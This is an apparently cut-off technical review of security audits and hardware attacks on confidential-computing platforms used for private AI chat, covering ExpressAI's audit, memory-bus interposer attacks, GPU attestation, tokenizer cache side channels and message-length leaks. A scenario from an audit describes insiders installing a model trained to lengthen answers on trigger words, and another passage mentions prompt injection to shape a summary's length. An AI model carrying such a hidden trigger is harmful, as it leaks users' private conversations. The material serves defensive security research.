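Among smaller companies that sell private AI chat, the clearest example of a published audit is the one of ExpressAI, a service from the VPN company ExpressVPN. *Pentest-Report ExpressVPN ExpressAI Client, Crypto & Infrastructure 03.2026* (Heiderich, Bleichenbacher et al., 2026) describes 22 days of work by five testers from the Berlin firm Cure53, who had the source code and a test copy of the service. ExpressAI runs on AMD SEV-SNP with NVIDIA GPUs.

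The auditors reported 19 findings, three of them high severity. ExpressVPN fixed 13 and left four unfixed, and the other two were false alarms.

The most basic problem was in the web page that users open. Its code marked the enclave's measurement as trusted without comparing it with anything, and it never checked AMD's signature on the attestation report. Someone with access to the company's servers could have substituted other software, and the page would still have shown the enclave as verified. WhatsApp's app made both checks even before its audit. ExpressVPN called the problem a leftover from development and fixed it during the testing.

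The checking code still reaches the user from ExpressVPN's own servers. A company that wanted to deceive one person could send that person a different page, which is harder to do with an app from an app store.

ExpressAI stores past chats, but it doesn't use a key service like dstack's. The keys come from the user's password, which never leaves the user's device:

1. The user's device combines the password with a salt, a value that should differ from user to user, and runs both through a deliberately slow function called Argon2. The result is the master key.
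2. It combines the master key with a chat's identifier and a label for the key's purpose to make the keys for that chat.

The testers found that every user had the same salt, so an attacker could compute the master key for a guessed password once and try it against every account. With separate salts, the attacker would have to repeat the slow calculation for each user. ExpressVPN fixed the flaw.

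ExpressVPN did not add forward secrecy. An attacker who learns a password needs only the chat's identifier to work out the keys for an old conversation. The identifier combines the time with a random number that has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to try quickly. Heiderich and colleagues recommended mixing in a temporary secret. ExpressVPN replied that it had deliberately made the password the root of trust so that people could reopen their stored chats.

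In this design, the company doesn't have the disk key, so a dishonest upgrade rule can't release it, but a weak or leaked password exposes the whole history. In Google's plan for server-side memory, the user's devices hold the keys, which avoids the risk of a weak password but leaves the user dependent on those devices.

The other two high-severity findings affected availability more than privacy. A logged-in user could reach an internal address for managing enclaves because the web server checked the request against its list of forbidden paths before fully decoding the address. The user could then change an enclave's settings, including its published keys. The testers expected any false keys to fail attestation, so the attack would have put models out of service without exposing chats. That conclusion depends on checks in the user's browser, two of which were missing when the audit began.

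The remaining finding was a previously unknown flaw in a library that reads Word documents. A specially made file could take a model offline for all users. The file arrived over the encrypted channel like any other message, so attestation did not protect against it, and ExpressVPN had to protect the program inside the CVM.

ExpressVPN chose not to restrict outgoing network traffic from the machines that run its CVMs, saying the finding mattered only in the extremely unlikely event that someone compromised the hypervisor. This is an odd reply, because CVMs are meant to protect against a compromised hypervisor. The refusal makes little difference against a dishonest operator, who could remove the restriction anyway.

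### Providers without a published audit

Searches turned up no published audit of Tinfoil, Privatemode or Confer, three other services that offer private AI inference.

Tinfoil bases its security claims on checks that customers can make. Its *Security and Privacy FAQ* explains that Tinfoil's software verifies on each connection that the enclave is running the published code and model weights, by comparing the attestation evidence with public transparency logs. In July 2026, Tinfoil still listed its freshness checks, and a feature that ties a customer to a particular software release, as beta.

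An older audit by Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi of the security firm Quarkslab covers BlindAI, an inference tool from Mithril Security. BlindAI used Intel's SGX, which typically protects one program instead of a whole virtual machine. The audit lists eight findings, seven of them informational. The other, of low severity, was that someone could exhaust the memory by sending several models, because BlindAI couldn't move any of them to disk.

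### A platform without a disk: AWS Nitro Enclaves

Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are TEEs of a different design. Each is a locked-down virtual machine that a customer splits off from an ordinary rented server. It has no disk or network connection of its own and communicates only with that server.

The LUKS2 flaw can't arise there in the same form, but an enclave can save data only by passing it to the parent server and getting it back later. The enclave has to encrypt the data and also check that what comes back is genuine and current, since the parent could return altered or old data.

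Amazon's key management service can limit a key to enclaves with an approved measurement, but anyone who can edit that rule can approve different software. Key release in dstack raises the same concern. Amazon also designs the hardware, runs the host and signs the attestation evidence, so customers have to trust one company, much as users of Google's Private AI Compute do.

Trail of Bits found that the platform lacked thorough documentation and mature tools, and identified potential bugs that could compromise an enclave. Poor documentation is a security problem because developers have to work out for themselves which inputs the parent server controls. Even with better-known tools, eight teams missed the same untrusted input in the LUKS2 flaw.

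## The chips themselves: physical attacks, GPU internals and vendor reviews

Every repair described so far depends on the processor keeping its keys secret and shutting out the host. Service auditors usually assume that it does. In their report for Trail of Bits, Hess and colleagues write that WhatsApp's guarantees hold only if nobody can extract secrets from any AMD processor a phone may connect to. They didn't test this, and their review excluded physical side channels, tampering, and AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware and drivers.

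Yet their threat model includes Meta employees with physical access to the servers, and the chip makers don't promise protection against them. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), a post by a maker of test equipment, notes that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. This gap long seemed unimportant because the attacks looked expensive. *TEE.fail* (2026) cites a 2020 study that put the cost of tapping a server's memory at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, who wrote the paper, did it for less than $1,000, and another team has since built a more powerful device from $159 worth of parts.

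### What memory encryption leaves out

Data travels between a server's processor and its main memory modules over wires called the memory bus. Someone who opens the server can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its motherboard slot. The processor encrypts a CVM's data before it leaves the chip, so the interposer picks up only ciphertext.

Chuang and colleagues found that Intel's servers encrypt this data deterministically, with a method called AES-XTS. In simplified form:

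C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is a 16-byte block of data, C is its ciphertext, E is encryption with a secret key, T is a value the processor calculates from the block's address, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. At a given address, the key and T stay the same from one write to the next, so the same data always produces the same ciphertext. AMD's memory encryption is deterministic too.

Suppose a program keeps a yes-or-no answer at one address, where "no" is always encrypted as 7F3A and "yes" as C210 (both values are invented). Someone watching the bus sees 7F3A, 7F3A, C210 and knows the answer changed on the third write. If they learn what the answer was at any one point, they can read every later one without the key. Cryptographic keys can leak in the same way when software handles them in small pieces with few possible values.

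Server memory also lacks integrity tags and counters. An integrity tag, like the authentication code that some projects added to their disk headers, would expose altered ciphertext. A counter would show whether a block is the latest version. Without one, an old block still decrypts correctly. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

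Intel gave up stronger protection to cover more memory. Its earlier SGX design for PCs avoided deterministic encryption but supported only 512 MB, while the server version uses deterministic encryption and supports up to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption engine, so Chuang and colleagues expect interposer attacks to keep working for the foreseeable future.

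### Five attacks on server memory

BadRAM, a 2024 attack that needed no interposer, altered the information that a memory module stores about itself, which tricked the processor into allowing access to encrypted memory. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* quotes the researchers as saying they could fake attestation reports and insert backdoors into any CVM protected by AMD's technology.

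AMD could fix the memory aliasing flaw. Its *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists firmware updates and recommends memory modules that lock their stored information. The fix also matters for remote attackers, because administrator-level software access was enough to carry out the attack on a machine with a non-compliant module.

In October 2025, Battering RAM got around start-up checks with an interposer that behaves normally at first and later redirects protected addresses. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it can corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents on both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, but only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the attacker needs limited physical access to the server's motherboard.

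WireTap, published the same month, only monitored the memory bus. It recovered the key that signs attestation evidence on Intel's SGX, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Anyone with that key can pose as genuine Intel hardware while running the code somewhere they can read everything.

TEE.fail extended WireTap to Intel TDX and to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that a machine uses to certify its attestation keys, from a machine with Intel's best security status, "UpToDate". With that key, they could sign any report they liked on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says that one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest trust level. The post gives the time needed as about 15 minutes,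 while Schneier on Security describes a three-minute attack.

On AMD's newest server chips, Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a CVM. The attack worked even with ciphertext hiding turned on, because that setting stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory but doesn't cover the bus. The keys belonged to software in the CVM, not to the chip, so this alone doesn't let anyone forge AMD attestation reports. The attack is still relevant to WhatsApp, whose CVMs also hold the private keys for their RA-TLS connections in software. Hess and colleagues advised accepting only AMD's Genoa chips or later because of cheap physical attacks on older ones. TEE.fail, which appeared two months after their final report, weakens that advice because it worked on the generation after Genoa.

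DDRop, from September 2026, is the first interposer attack on DDR5 that changes what the processor reads rather than only observing the memory bus. The interposer makes a memory module ignore a write, so the processor reads back the old data as if it were new. On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to read another virtual machine's memory and to give a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one. Intel offers a stronger integrity mode that blocks the memory reads but not the forged measurement.

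Even researchers who use these systems can overestimate their protections. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) states that Intel TDX hardware detects the replay of old memory contents, a claim that DDRop disproved a month later.

| Attack | Access and cost | Hardware | Could the attacker forge attestation? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Under $10 and physical access, or software access where a module is non-compliant | AMD Milan and Genoa | Yes | ITPro, AMD |
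| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50, one interposer | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | It can expose SGX attestation keys | KU Leuven, Intel |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000, one interposer | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Yes | SecurityWeek |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000, one interposer and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Yes on Intel, which also defeated a GPU check | Chuang and colleagues |
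| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts, one brief visit and control of the host | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Yes on Intel TDX | De Meulemeester and colleagues |

The vendors responded to the four later attacks by saying that their products don't promise protection against physical attacks. Intel doesn't plan to issue a public vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. It suggests using its integrity mode against Battering RAM, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that these attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies responded to DDRop in the same way and that the attack has a more limited effect on AMD's chips.

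The vendors are consistent, since AMD's technical paper on SEV-SNP already excluded physical attacks. But a company that advertises protection from its own staff can't rely on the chip alone.

### How a forged CPU report defeats the GPU check

Chuang and colleagues also got past NVIDIA's attestation without breaking an NVIDIA chip, by presenting genuine evidence from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They tested this on a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat page for a language model, both built with dstack. Both applications passed the GPU check while running without TEE protection.

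This was possible because NVIDIA's signature proves only that some GPU is in the right state. The client relies on the attested software in the CVM to confirm that the CVM is using that GPU. An attacker who can forge the CVM's attestation report can replace that software. WhatsApp's GPU check relies on the CVM in the same way.

### What outsiders could establish about NVIDIA's design

TEE.fail offers little evidence of how well the GPU protects data when the CVM is sound. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University studied this on the H100, the chip in WhatsApp's service, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). NVIDIA publishes overviews, patents and the source code of some drivers, but the GPU's firmware is closed, as is much of CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU. The researchers modified the open drivers to record the drivers' exchanges with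 the GPU, intercepted calls to the closed software and compared the results with the patents.

Researchers reconstructed much of the GPU's start-up process. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver in the confidential virtual machine and the GPU then agree on a master secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. For attestation, the GPU starts from a secret that NVIDIA fuses into each chip, and the checking software compares up to 64 measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.

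The confidential mode also blocks outside access to most of the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that hold its settings. Gu and colleagues tried to read the whole 16 MB register space from outside, which took about 4.2 million reads. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 locations) in confidential mode. The researchers couldn't tell what most of these locations do or whether they are dangerous, because NVIDIA doesn't document them.

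They then examined six routes by which data moves between the CVM and the GPU, all of which cross memory or wiring that the host can reach:

| Route | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GPU | The GPU and driver encrypt the contents but not the queue information. The host can follow the commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop them |
| Memory transfers through the GPU's system processor | The contents are safe, but large transfers take longer, which can reveal their size |
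| Error reports | The host can see that an error has occurred, a low risk |
| Memory shared between CPU and GPU | Most structures are safe, but the queue that sets up the protected channels is exposed. Signed commands may still prevent abuse |
| Erasing GPU memory | The host can see the signed commands and could falsify the signal that erasure has finished |
| CUDA programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

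The unknown route matters most for an AI service because it carries user data, model weights and the code that runs on the GPU. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch encryption keys, which suggests that it encrypts this data. They call their account of how it uses the keys "reasoned speculation". They reported the weaknesses they found to NVIDIA. None exposed a user's prompt, but the leaked details could help someone infer what the GPU is doing.

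Unlike a server's main processor, the GPU has its memory inside the same package as the chip, so an attacker can't simply slip an interposer under it. The GPU has to hold its working data there unencrypted, but Gu and colleagues consider probing this memory technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA also leaves such attacks out of scope.

Their tests covered a single GPU, because their machine didn't support confidential mode across several, and large models often need more than one. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance*, NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation encrypts the links between GPUs as well as the connection to the main processor, and releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. But that study measures speed and doesn't test these protections.

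### Software attacks and the people who find them

An operator can sometimes attack a server without opening it. Over 13 months, an overlapping group of researchers published three attacks that corrupt the table in which AMD's chips record who owns each page of memory. All three do this while SEV-SNP is starting up. They include RMPocalypse, published in October 2025, and Fabricked, published in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* that Fabricked succeeded every time, without physical access, and could read a CVM's memory and forge attestation reports. AMD has issued firmware updates for Fabricked.

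Mior, which became public in November 2026, has the same effects and isn't stopped by the fix for Fabricked. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that it worked in all 1,000 attempts on one of AMD's newest chips. The researchers think the two previous generations may be vulnerable too, but they didn't test them. The attacker must control the hypervisor, the machine's start-up firmware and a plug-in device such as a graphics card. An operator's engineers could well control all three. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the team's own page, calls the attack software-only.

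AMD's threat model does cover hostile start-up firmware, so AMD treats these attacks as flaws to fix. It has listed new security firmware for Mior, dated 12 August, and planned to give server makers the remaining update in December. For a service on AMD hardware, the software attacks of 2026 are in one way worse than the interposers, because they forge AMD's attestation reports on current chips. But AMD can patch the flaws, and clients can then refuse chips at an older patch level. Hess and colleagues advised Meta to patch AMD firmware flaws as soon as they become public, and to do so in a way that lets outsiders confirm the patches later in the transparency log.

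Reviews of the platforms themselves come mostly from universities and from Google, a large customer of AMD and Intel. Google's Project Zero and cloud security teams published a review of AMD's security processor in 2022, and Google published one of Intel TDX in 2023. Gu and colleagues include both in a list of research that has uncovered flaws in these technologies, with eight publications on AMD and four on Intel. The list predates Fabricked, Mior and DDRop.

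Google has kept looking for flaws since then. It discovered the weak signature check on AMD's microcode in February 2025, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, and people at Google also worked on DDRop. This research continues after a service audit ends, so an audit that assumes the processor is secure gradually loses value even if the service itself doesn't change.

### Whether a guarded data centre is enough

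Providers often reply that nobody could carry out a physical attack in a secure data centre. Secret Labs, which runs AI services in TEEs, called TEE.fail "effectively impossible" there because cloud companies control and monitor access. It said outside attackers would also have to redirect users' traffic to their own servers. Phala (2025) told its cloud customers that they remained fully protected.

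This reply is fair if the attacker is an outsider and the client accepts only machines in that data centre. Otherwise the guards don't help, as was the case for WhatsApp while its app accepted any AMD chip. Phala concedes that attestation alone doesn't prove where a workload runs.

The reply is much weaker when the adversary works for the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, system administrators and contractors among the people who could install their device. Someone could also install it while the hardware is in transit, or law enforcement could compel access. After a single visit, the attacker can do the rest through software. An insider may also control the network, and could then redirect traffic with little difficulty.

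In an appendix on physical attacks against WhatsApp's service, Hess and colleagues recommend chip enrolment, custody records and tamper-evident seals to counter different attackers. Enrolment stops someone who attacks their own chip elsewhere, provided Meta can confirm that every enrolled chip is in its custody and in a production server. Custody records make it harder to enrol a chip whose key someone has already extracted, and seals would reveal that someone had opened a machine after installation.

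Together, these measures would make an attack difficult for a lone engineer, who would have to open an enrolled server without breaking a seal or being noticed by colleagues. The engineer would also see only the requests that reached that machine, and WhatsApp's anonymous routing makes it hard to direct a chosen person's messages there.

The protections do much less against the company as a whole, because it keeps the list of chips, writes the custody records and applies the seals. Hess and colleagues therefore want outside parties to be able to verify the physical security measures eventually. Apple has gone some way towards this, with an outside observer at its own data centres and a public ledger of the Google Cloud hardware it uses. Some smaller providers, including Phala and Secret Labs, have formed Proof of Cloud, which Chuang and colleagues say aims to let users confirm that TEE hardware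 is in a secure location, or accept only specific processors. Intel similarly suggests that owners identify the platforms they control during attestation. All these schemes require users to trust whoever inspects the building instead of the operator.

Better hardware could reduce the need for inspection, but it won't be available soon. In November 2026, AMD announced chips with a built-in sensor layer that detects physical attacks and stops the chip from starting if someone tampers with it. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* says that samples aren't due until the second half of 2027. The chips belong to the Versal family, for uses such as defence and network equipment, and not to the EPYC family that runs CVMs. Even on an EPYC chip, these sensors would monitor the processor and might not detect an interposer, which sits beside the memory module.

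## Side channels: memory access, message size and speculative execution

An operator who controls the host can use side channels to learn about a CVM's data without opening the server or breaking encryption. These channels leak information through timing, message size, memory access patterns or power use. The auditors of WhatsApp and Google reported several side channels, most of which were still open when their reports appeared. Researchers have since measured how much some of these channels reveal.

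### What a hostile host can observe

A processor keeps recently used data in caches, small on-chip memories that are faster to read than main memory. A program that shares a cache with another can therefore time its own reads to infer which pieces of memory, usually 64 bytes each, the other program has used, without seeing their contents.

*I Know What You Said* (2025) describes a program without special privileges that spies on a language model running on the same computer. The program could infer the model's tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. But noise in the cache produced wrong and missing tokens, and the program recovered the prompt's tokens out of order because the model processes them in parallel.

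A host gets a much clearer view, because it schedules the CVM, chooses which programs run beside it and can interrupt it at any time to check the cache. SEV-Step, a research framework for AMD's chips, lets a host run a CVM one instruction at a time (single-stepping). Trail of Bits warned that a host can use such tools to learn which memory each instruction touches, though they may slow the CVM noticeably. Researchers have got past the defences against single-stepping in Intel's TDX, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026).

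Memory encryption doesn't prevent this attack because the attacker needs only the addresses. The usual defence is constant-time code, which performs the same steps and reads the same addresses whatever the secret is. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe checking that code is constant-time as a classic goal of cryptography reviews. They didn't try to rule out leaks in the processor hardware, which they called "essentially an accepted risk" in a system of this size and complexity.

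### The tokenizer's table lookups

Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, which follows the same steps for any text. But as Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *OTRO*, the tokenizer converts text into numbered tokens by looking up pieces of it in tables, so the memory addresses it reads depend on what the user wrote.

At the time of the audit, WhatsApp's model CVMs used a tokenizer called tiktoken. Trail of Bits found that its memory accesses depended on the messages, both in the pattern-matching step that finds the next chunk of text and in lookups in a hash table of known chunks (finding 26). The hash table calculated each chunk's location from the chunk itself without a secret key, which made it much easier to work out which chunk belonged to which location.

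Suppose the entries for "divorce" and "holiday" are in different 64-byte blocks of memory. A host that sees the CVM read the block containing "divorce" learns something about the conversation, even though everything in memory is encrypted.

Trail of Bits again recommended turning off simultaneous multithreading, which Meta has since done on its hosts. For the longer term, the auditors suggested randomly rearranging the table for every message, or running the tokenizer on the phone so the CVM would receive only token numbers. They also suggested a separate review of tiktoken. The finding remained unresolved, and Meta replied that it would follow the research and keep hardening its systems.

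Moving the tokenizer to the phone would protect the prompt but not necessarily the summary, because software also has to convert the model's output back into text. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) deals with reconstructing local models' outputs from cache traces.

### Prompts recovered from an encrypted CVM

Trail of Bits did not try cache attacks on WhatsApp. TDXRay, a project by another team, tried them on Intel TDX, and Lee and colleagues report that it recovered users' prompts with over 90% similarity to the original text, across several model families. The confidential virtual machine ran unmodified software, and its memory stayed encrypted.

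TDXRay worked because many tokenizers build tokens by fixed rules. In byte-pair encoding, the tokenizer splits a word into characters and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that ranks highest in a merge table. Lee and colleagues use the word "BPE" as an example, with an underscore marking the space before it. The tokenizer joins "_" with "B" (rank 426), then "P" with "E" (rank 1,687), and stops with two tokens, "_B" and "PE", because the table has no further match. The same text always causes the same lookups, so a complete record of the lookups reveals nearly as much as the text itself.

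The attacker needs control of the host's software and has to locate the tables once beforehand. Their locations stay the same until the tokenizer's process restarts, so choosing a random layout at start-up doesn't help much. This supports the auditors' suggestion of a new layout for every message. TDXRay's result is for Intel's chips, and WhatsApp runs on AMD's, so the result doesn't show how well an attack on WhatsApp would work.

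A more thorough defence is oblivious RAM (ORAM), which hides which entry a program wants by making every sequence of lookups look alike. Square-root ORAM stores the entries in a secret random order, together with some dummy entries. The program keeps the entries it has already used in a small private store. If it needs one of them again, it reads a dummy instead, so an observer never sees the same address read twice before the next reshuffle. The program has to reshuffle everything after as many lookups as there are dummies. A table of 10,000 entries would have 100 dummies and need reshuffling after every 100 lookups.

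Lee and colleagues compared the cost of several defences:

| Defence | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| The oblivious tables that the TDXRay team tried | 53 to 369 times slower on the tokenizer path |
| A better-tuned version of a similar design | Tokenizer 19.3 times slower, and the first word of the answer takes 3.1 times as long on average |
| Running the tokenizer on the GPU | Tokenizer 631.7 times slower |
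| OTRO, their own design | No added wait for the first word with prompts of realistic length, on three of four models |

OTRO is fast because a tokenizer's tables never change, so the CVM can keep several shuffled copies and use some while it reshuffles another. It can also save time by tokenizing one part of a long prompt while the GPU processes the previous part. The team tested OTRO in an Intel TDX CVM with an NVIDIA H100, using versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The copies use extra memory, and the length of the prompt is still visible.

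Other speed-ups in the software can also create side channels. *SparSEEty* (2026) is about extracting tokens from serving systems that exploit sparsity, which saves time by skipping calculations that contribute little. The calculations a system can skip may depend on the text.

### Speculative execution and timing flaws

Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces of the data it fetched stay in the cache. A Spectre attack manipulates these guesses so that the processor fetches secret data, then examines the traces. It can expose secrets even in constant-time code, because the leak comes from steps that the program does not take in normal execution.

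Trail of Bits found that the Linux kernel in WhatsApp's CVMs reported itself as vulnerable to both main variants of Spectre (finding 25). The two encryption libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, have no Spectre defences of their own and rely on the hardware, the kernel and the compiler. Meta turned on the recommended protections through the kernel's start-up options, which are included in the launch measurement, so the host can't remove them without changing the measurement. The auditors had also recommended recompiling the libraries with extra protection, but their note on the fix mentions only the kernel.

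Both libraries were also out of date (finding 24), and each had a published timing flaw: the time it took to use a secret key could reveal something about the key. The flaw in Mbed TLS affected RSA keys, and the one in OpenSSL affected elliptic-curve signatures. According to Trail of Bits, neither directly affected a function that the CVMs used. OpenSSL did all the work with private keys, so the Mbed TLS flaw didn't apply. Code that Bakos Lang and colleagues reproduce shows that the CVM's connection key was an RSA key, which the OpenSSL flaw doesn't affect.

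Meta updated Mbed TLS but kept the old OpenSSL, because the newest version was much slower and Meta saw no realistic way to exploit the flaw. That is reasonable for this flaw, but the auditors were more concerned about future ones. Companies often give timing flaws low priority because an attacker who can measure so precisely on an ordinary server has usually broken in already, but a CVM's host has that ability from the start. Trail of Bits therefore advised Meta to set separate rules for deciding which flaws are urgent in its TEEs. Meta's general policy, as Bakos Lang and colleagues describe it, requires repairs for any flaw that scores 4 or more out of 10.

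### What message length reveals

Encryption hides a message's content but usually not its length. An observer on the network can therefore estimate the length of a prompt or an answer from the size of the encrypted data.

Trail of Bits describes a scenario (finding 16) in which a group of Meta engineers installs a model trained to give a much longer answer whenever the prompt contains certain words. The extra text could be invisible characters, so the user wouldn't notice. The engineers could then pick out the long answers in the encrypted traffic and learn that someone had used one of the words. Each answer reveals very little, but that information could help them choose whom to attack by other means.

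Bakos Lang and colleagues found the same gap and a second problem. The phone's first message on the encrypted connection lists the encryption methods it supports, so the message's size can reveal the phone's software version. This partly undermines the relay, which should make all requests look alike. They also noted that someone in a chat could use prompt injection to make the model produce a summary of a recognisable length.

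Google's service had no padding either. Anderson and colleagues mentioned this in their notes but did not record it as a finding. They wrote that length alone usually isn't enough to exploit but can help an observer guess the text in some applications. The timing of a request can also reveal information, for instance if a phone requests a summary whenever a call or an email arrives. They advised padding for especially sensitive uses.

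Both of WhatsApp's auditors suggested a padding scheme called Padmé. It rounds each message up to one of a limited set of lengths, with bigger steps for longer messages. For a message of L bytes, the rule is:

1. Calculate E = ⌊log₂ L⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
2. Calculate S = ⌊log₂ E⌋ + 1.
3. Round L up to the next multiple of 2^(E − S).

For 1,000 bytes, E is 9 and S is 4, so the step is 2⁵, or 32 bytes. Every message from 993 to 1,024 bytes is padded to 1,024, the next multiple of 32. An observer sees only 16 different lengths, instead of 512, for messages of 513 to 1,024 bytes.

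| Original length | Padded length | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| 129 bytes | 144 bytes | 11.6% |
| 1,000 bytes | 1,024 bytes | 2.4% |
| 1,025 bytes | 1,088 bytes | 6.1% |
| 10,000 bytes | 10,240 bytes | 2.4% |

Bakos Lang and colleagues give an average overhead of about 12%, but under the formula that is roughly the maximum, which occurs for the 129-byte message in the table.

Padmé blurs small differences in length, but it wouldn't stop the engineers in the scenario above, who could train their model to give answers ten times as long. Trail of Bits therefore also recommended a strict maximum length. Padding every answer to that maximum would hide the length completely, but if the limit were 8,000 bytes, a 1,000-byte summary would become eight times as large.

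Bakos Lang and colleagues wanted padding both in the outer layer of encryption and inside the connection to the CVM. The app now uses TLS 1.3, which has padding built in. Meta considered the leak too small to justify the work and accepted the risk.

### Guessing the topic of a streamed answer

Many AI services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. An eavesdropper then sees the size of each packet and the time between packets, instead of only the total size of the answer. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether these sizes and timings reveal what a conversation is about.

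"Whisper Leak" tests whether encrypted traffic alone can reveal that a user is asking a language model about one sensitive topic, whether money laundering is legal. The researchers wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the traffic and tested them on versions of the question left out of the training data.

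The score combines the share of target conversations a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Scores for Google's Gemini models ranged from 81.9% to 84.0%, possibly because Google sends many tokens in each packet. The lowest scores were 71.2% for Amazon's Nova Lite, 76.9% for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and 77.5% for Amazon's Nova Pro.

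A real eavesdropper would be looking for a rare topic in a great deal of traffic. For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or projected that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic.

This projection is less certain than the scores. If a classifier found 20% of the target conversations but wrongly flagged one unrelated conversation in 10,000, it would raise five false alarms for every correct one. The experiment used fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, too few to reliably detect such a low error rate. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. But they tested only single questions, and an eavesdropper who followed a longer conversation or collected more training data might do better.

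They also tried three defences on GPT-4o mini, a model on which the defences worked less well than on most others:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in bursts |
| Sending fake packets in between | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

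For most other models, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding after McDonald and Bar Or alerted them. The two researchers think this probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, although the score stays high.

None of the services tested ran in a TEE, but a TEE alone wouldn't change the result, because it protects data inside the machine but doesn't hide the size of the packets that leave it. The relay wouldn't stop an eavesdropper on the user's own network either, because an internet provider already knows whose connection it is watching. A summary sent all at once reveals much less than a streamed chat.

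### How far the operators' argument holds

Meta told both auditors that a sophisticated attack using message length would reveal minimal information about unidentified users. That is a fair answer if the attacker is an insider who sees only the total length of a summary. It is weaker if someone is watching one person's connection, and weaker still for a service that streams long answers. Google argued that the traffic of many users hides each one, but that argument was about matching request times, not message length.

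The argument is least convincing for the tokenizer. TDXRay recovered most of the text rather than one small fact about it, and it assumes the attacker these services are meant to stop. WhatsApp's anonymous routing still makes it hard to choose a victim, but an attacker may soon identify the victims anyway, because display names and the messages themselves often reveal who is talking.

Trail of Bits nevertheless rated the tokenizer finding informational, which it defines as posing no immediate risk but being relevant to good practice. Auditors have practical reasons to rate side channels this way. Demonstrating one can be a research project in itself, and an audit has to cover the whole system in limited time. Without a demonstration, auditors have no proven damage to rate. A complete fix may also depend on chip makers or on techniques that are still too slow. Trail of Bits didn't have OTRO's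 results to cite in February 2025.

The informational rating still seems inconsistent with Trail of Bits' own scale, which has an "undetermined" level for risks whose extent the auditors didn't establish. The auditors didn't use that level for any finding, although they wrote that the tokenizer needed further investigation to determine the risk. Readers who skip informational findings would miss the tokenizer issue. Trail of Bits recommended follow-up reviews focused on side channels and on attacks from the host as Meta hardens its CVMs.

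## How audits are scoped, rated and published

The number of findings in an audit, and how many of them count as fixed, depend on choices about scope, effort and wording. Five published reviews of systems from Meta and Google show how much those choices matter. Trail of Bits and NCC Group each reviewed WhatsApp Private Processing, and NCC Group also reviewed Google's Private AI Compute. Its other two reviews, from 2022 and 2025, cover Google Confidential Space, a cloud product that runs a customer's program in a CVM and can prove to others which program it is running. Pey, Gazdag and Costa wrote the 2025 review, *Confidential Space Security Assessment*.

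| Review | Dates | Effort | What the auditors worked with | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, Trail of Bits | 3–28 February 2025, fix checks in April, May and August | 12 engineer-weeks by six consultants, plus five engineer-days on fixes | Source code, documents and running machines | Physical attacks, log filtering, containers, other companies' services and firmware |
| WhatsApp, Bakos Lang and colleagues | First half of 2025, retests in April | 115 person-days | Mostly source code, some tests on development machines | Other companies' services, outside code that the service depends on |
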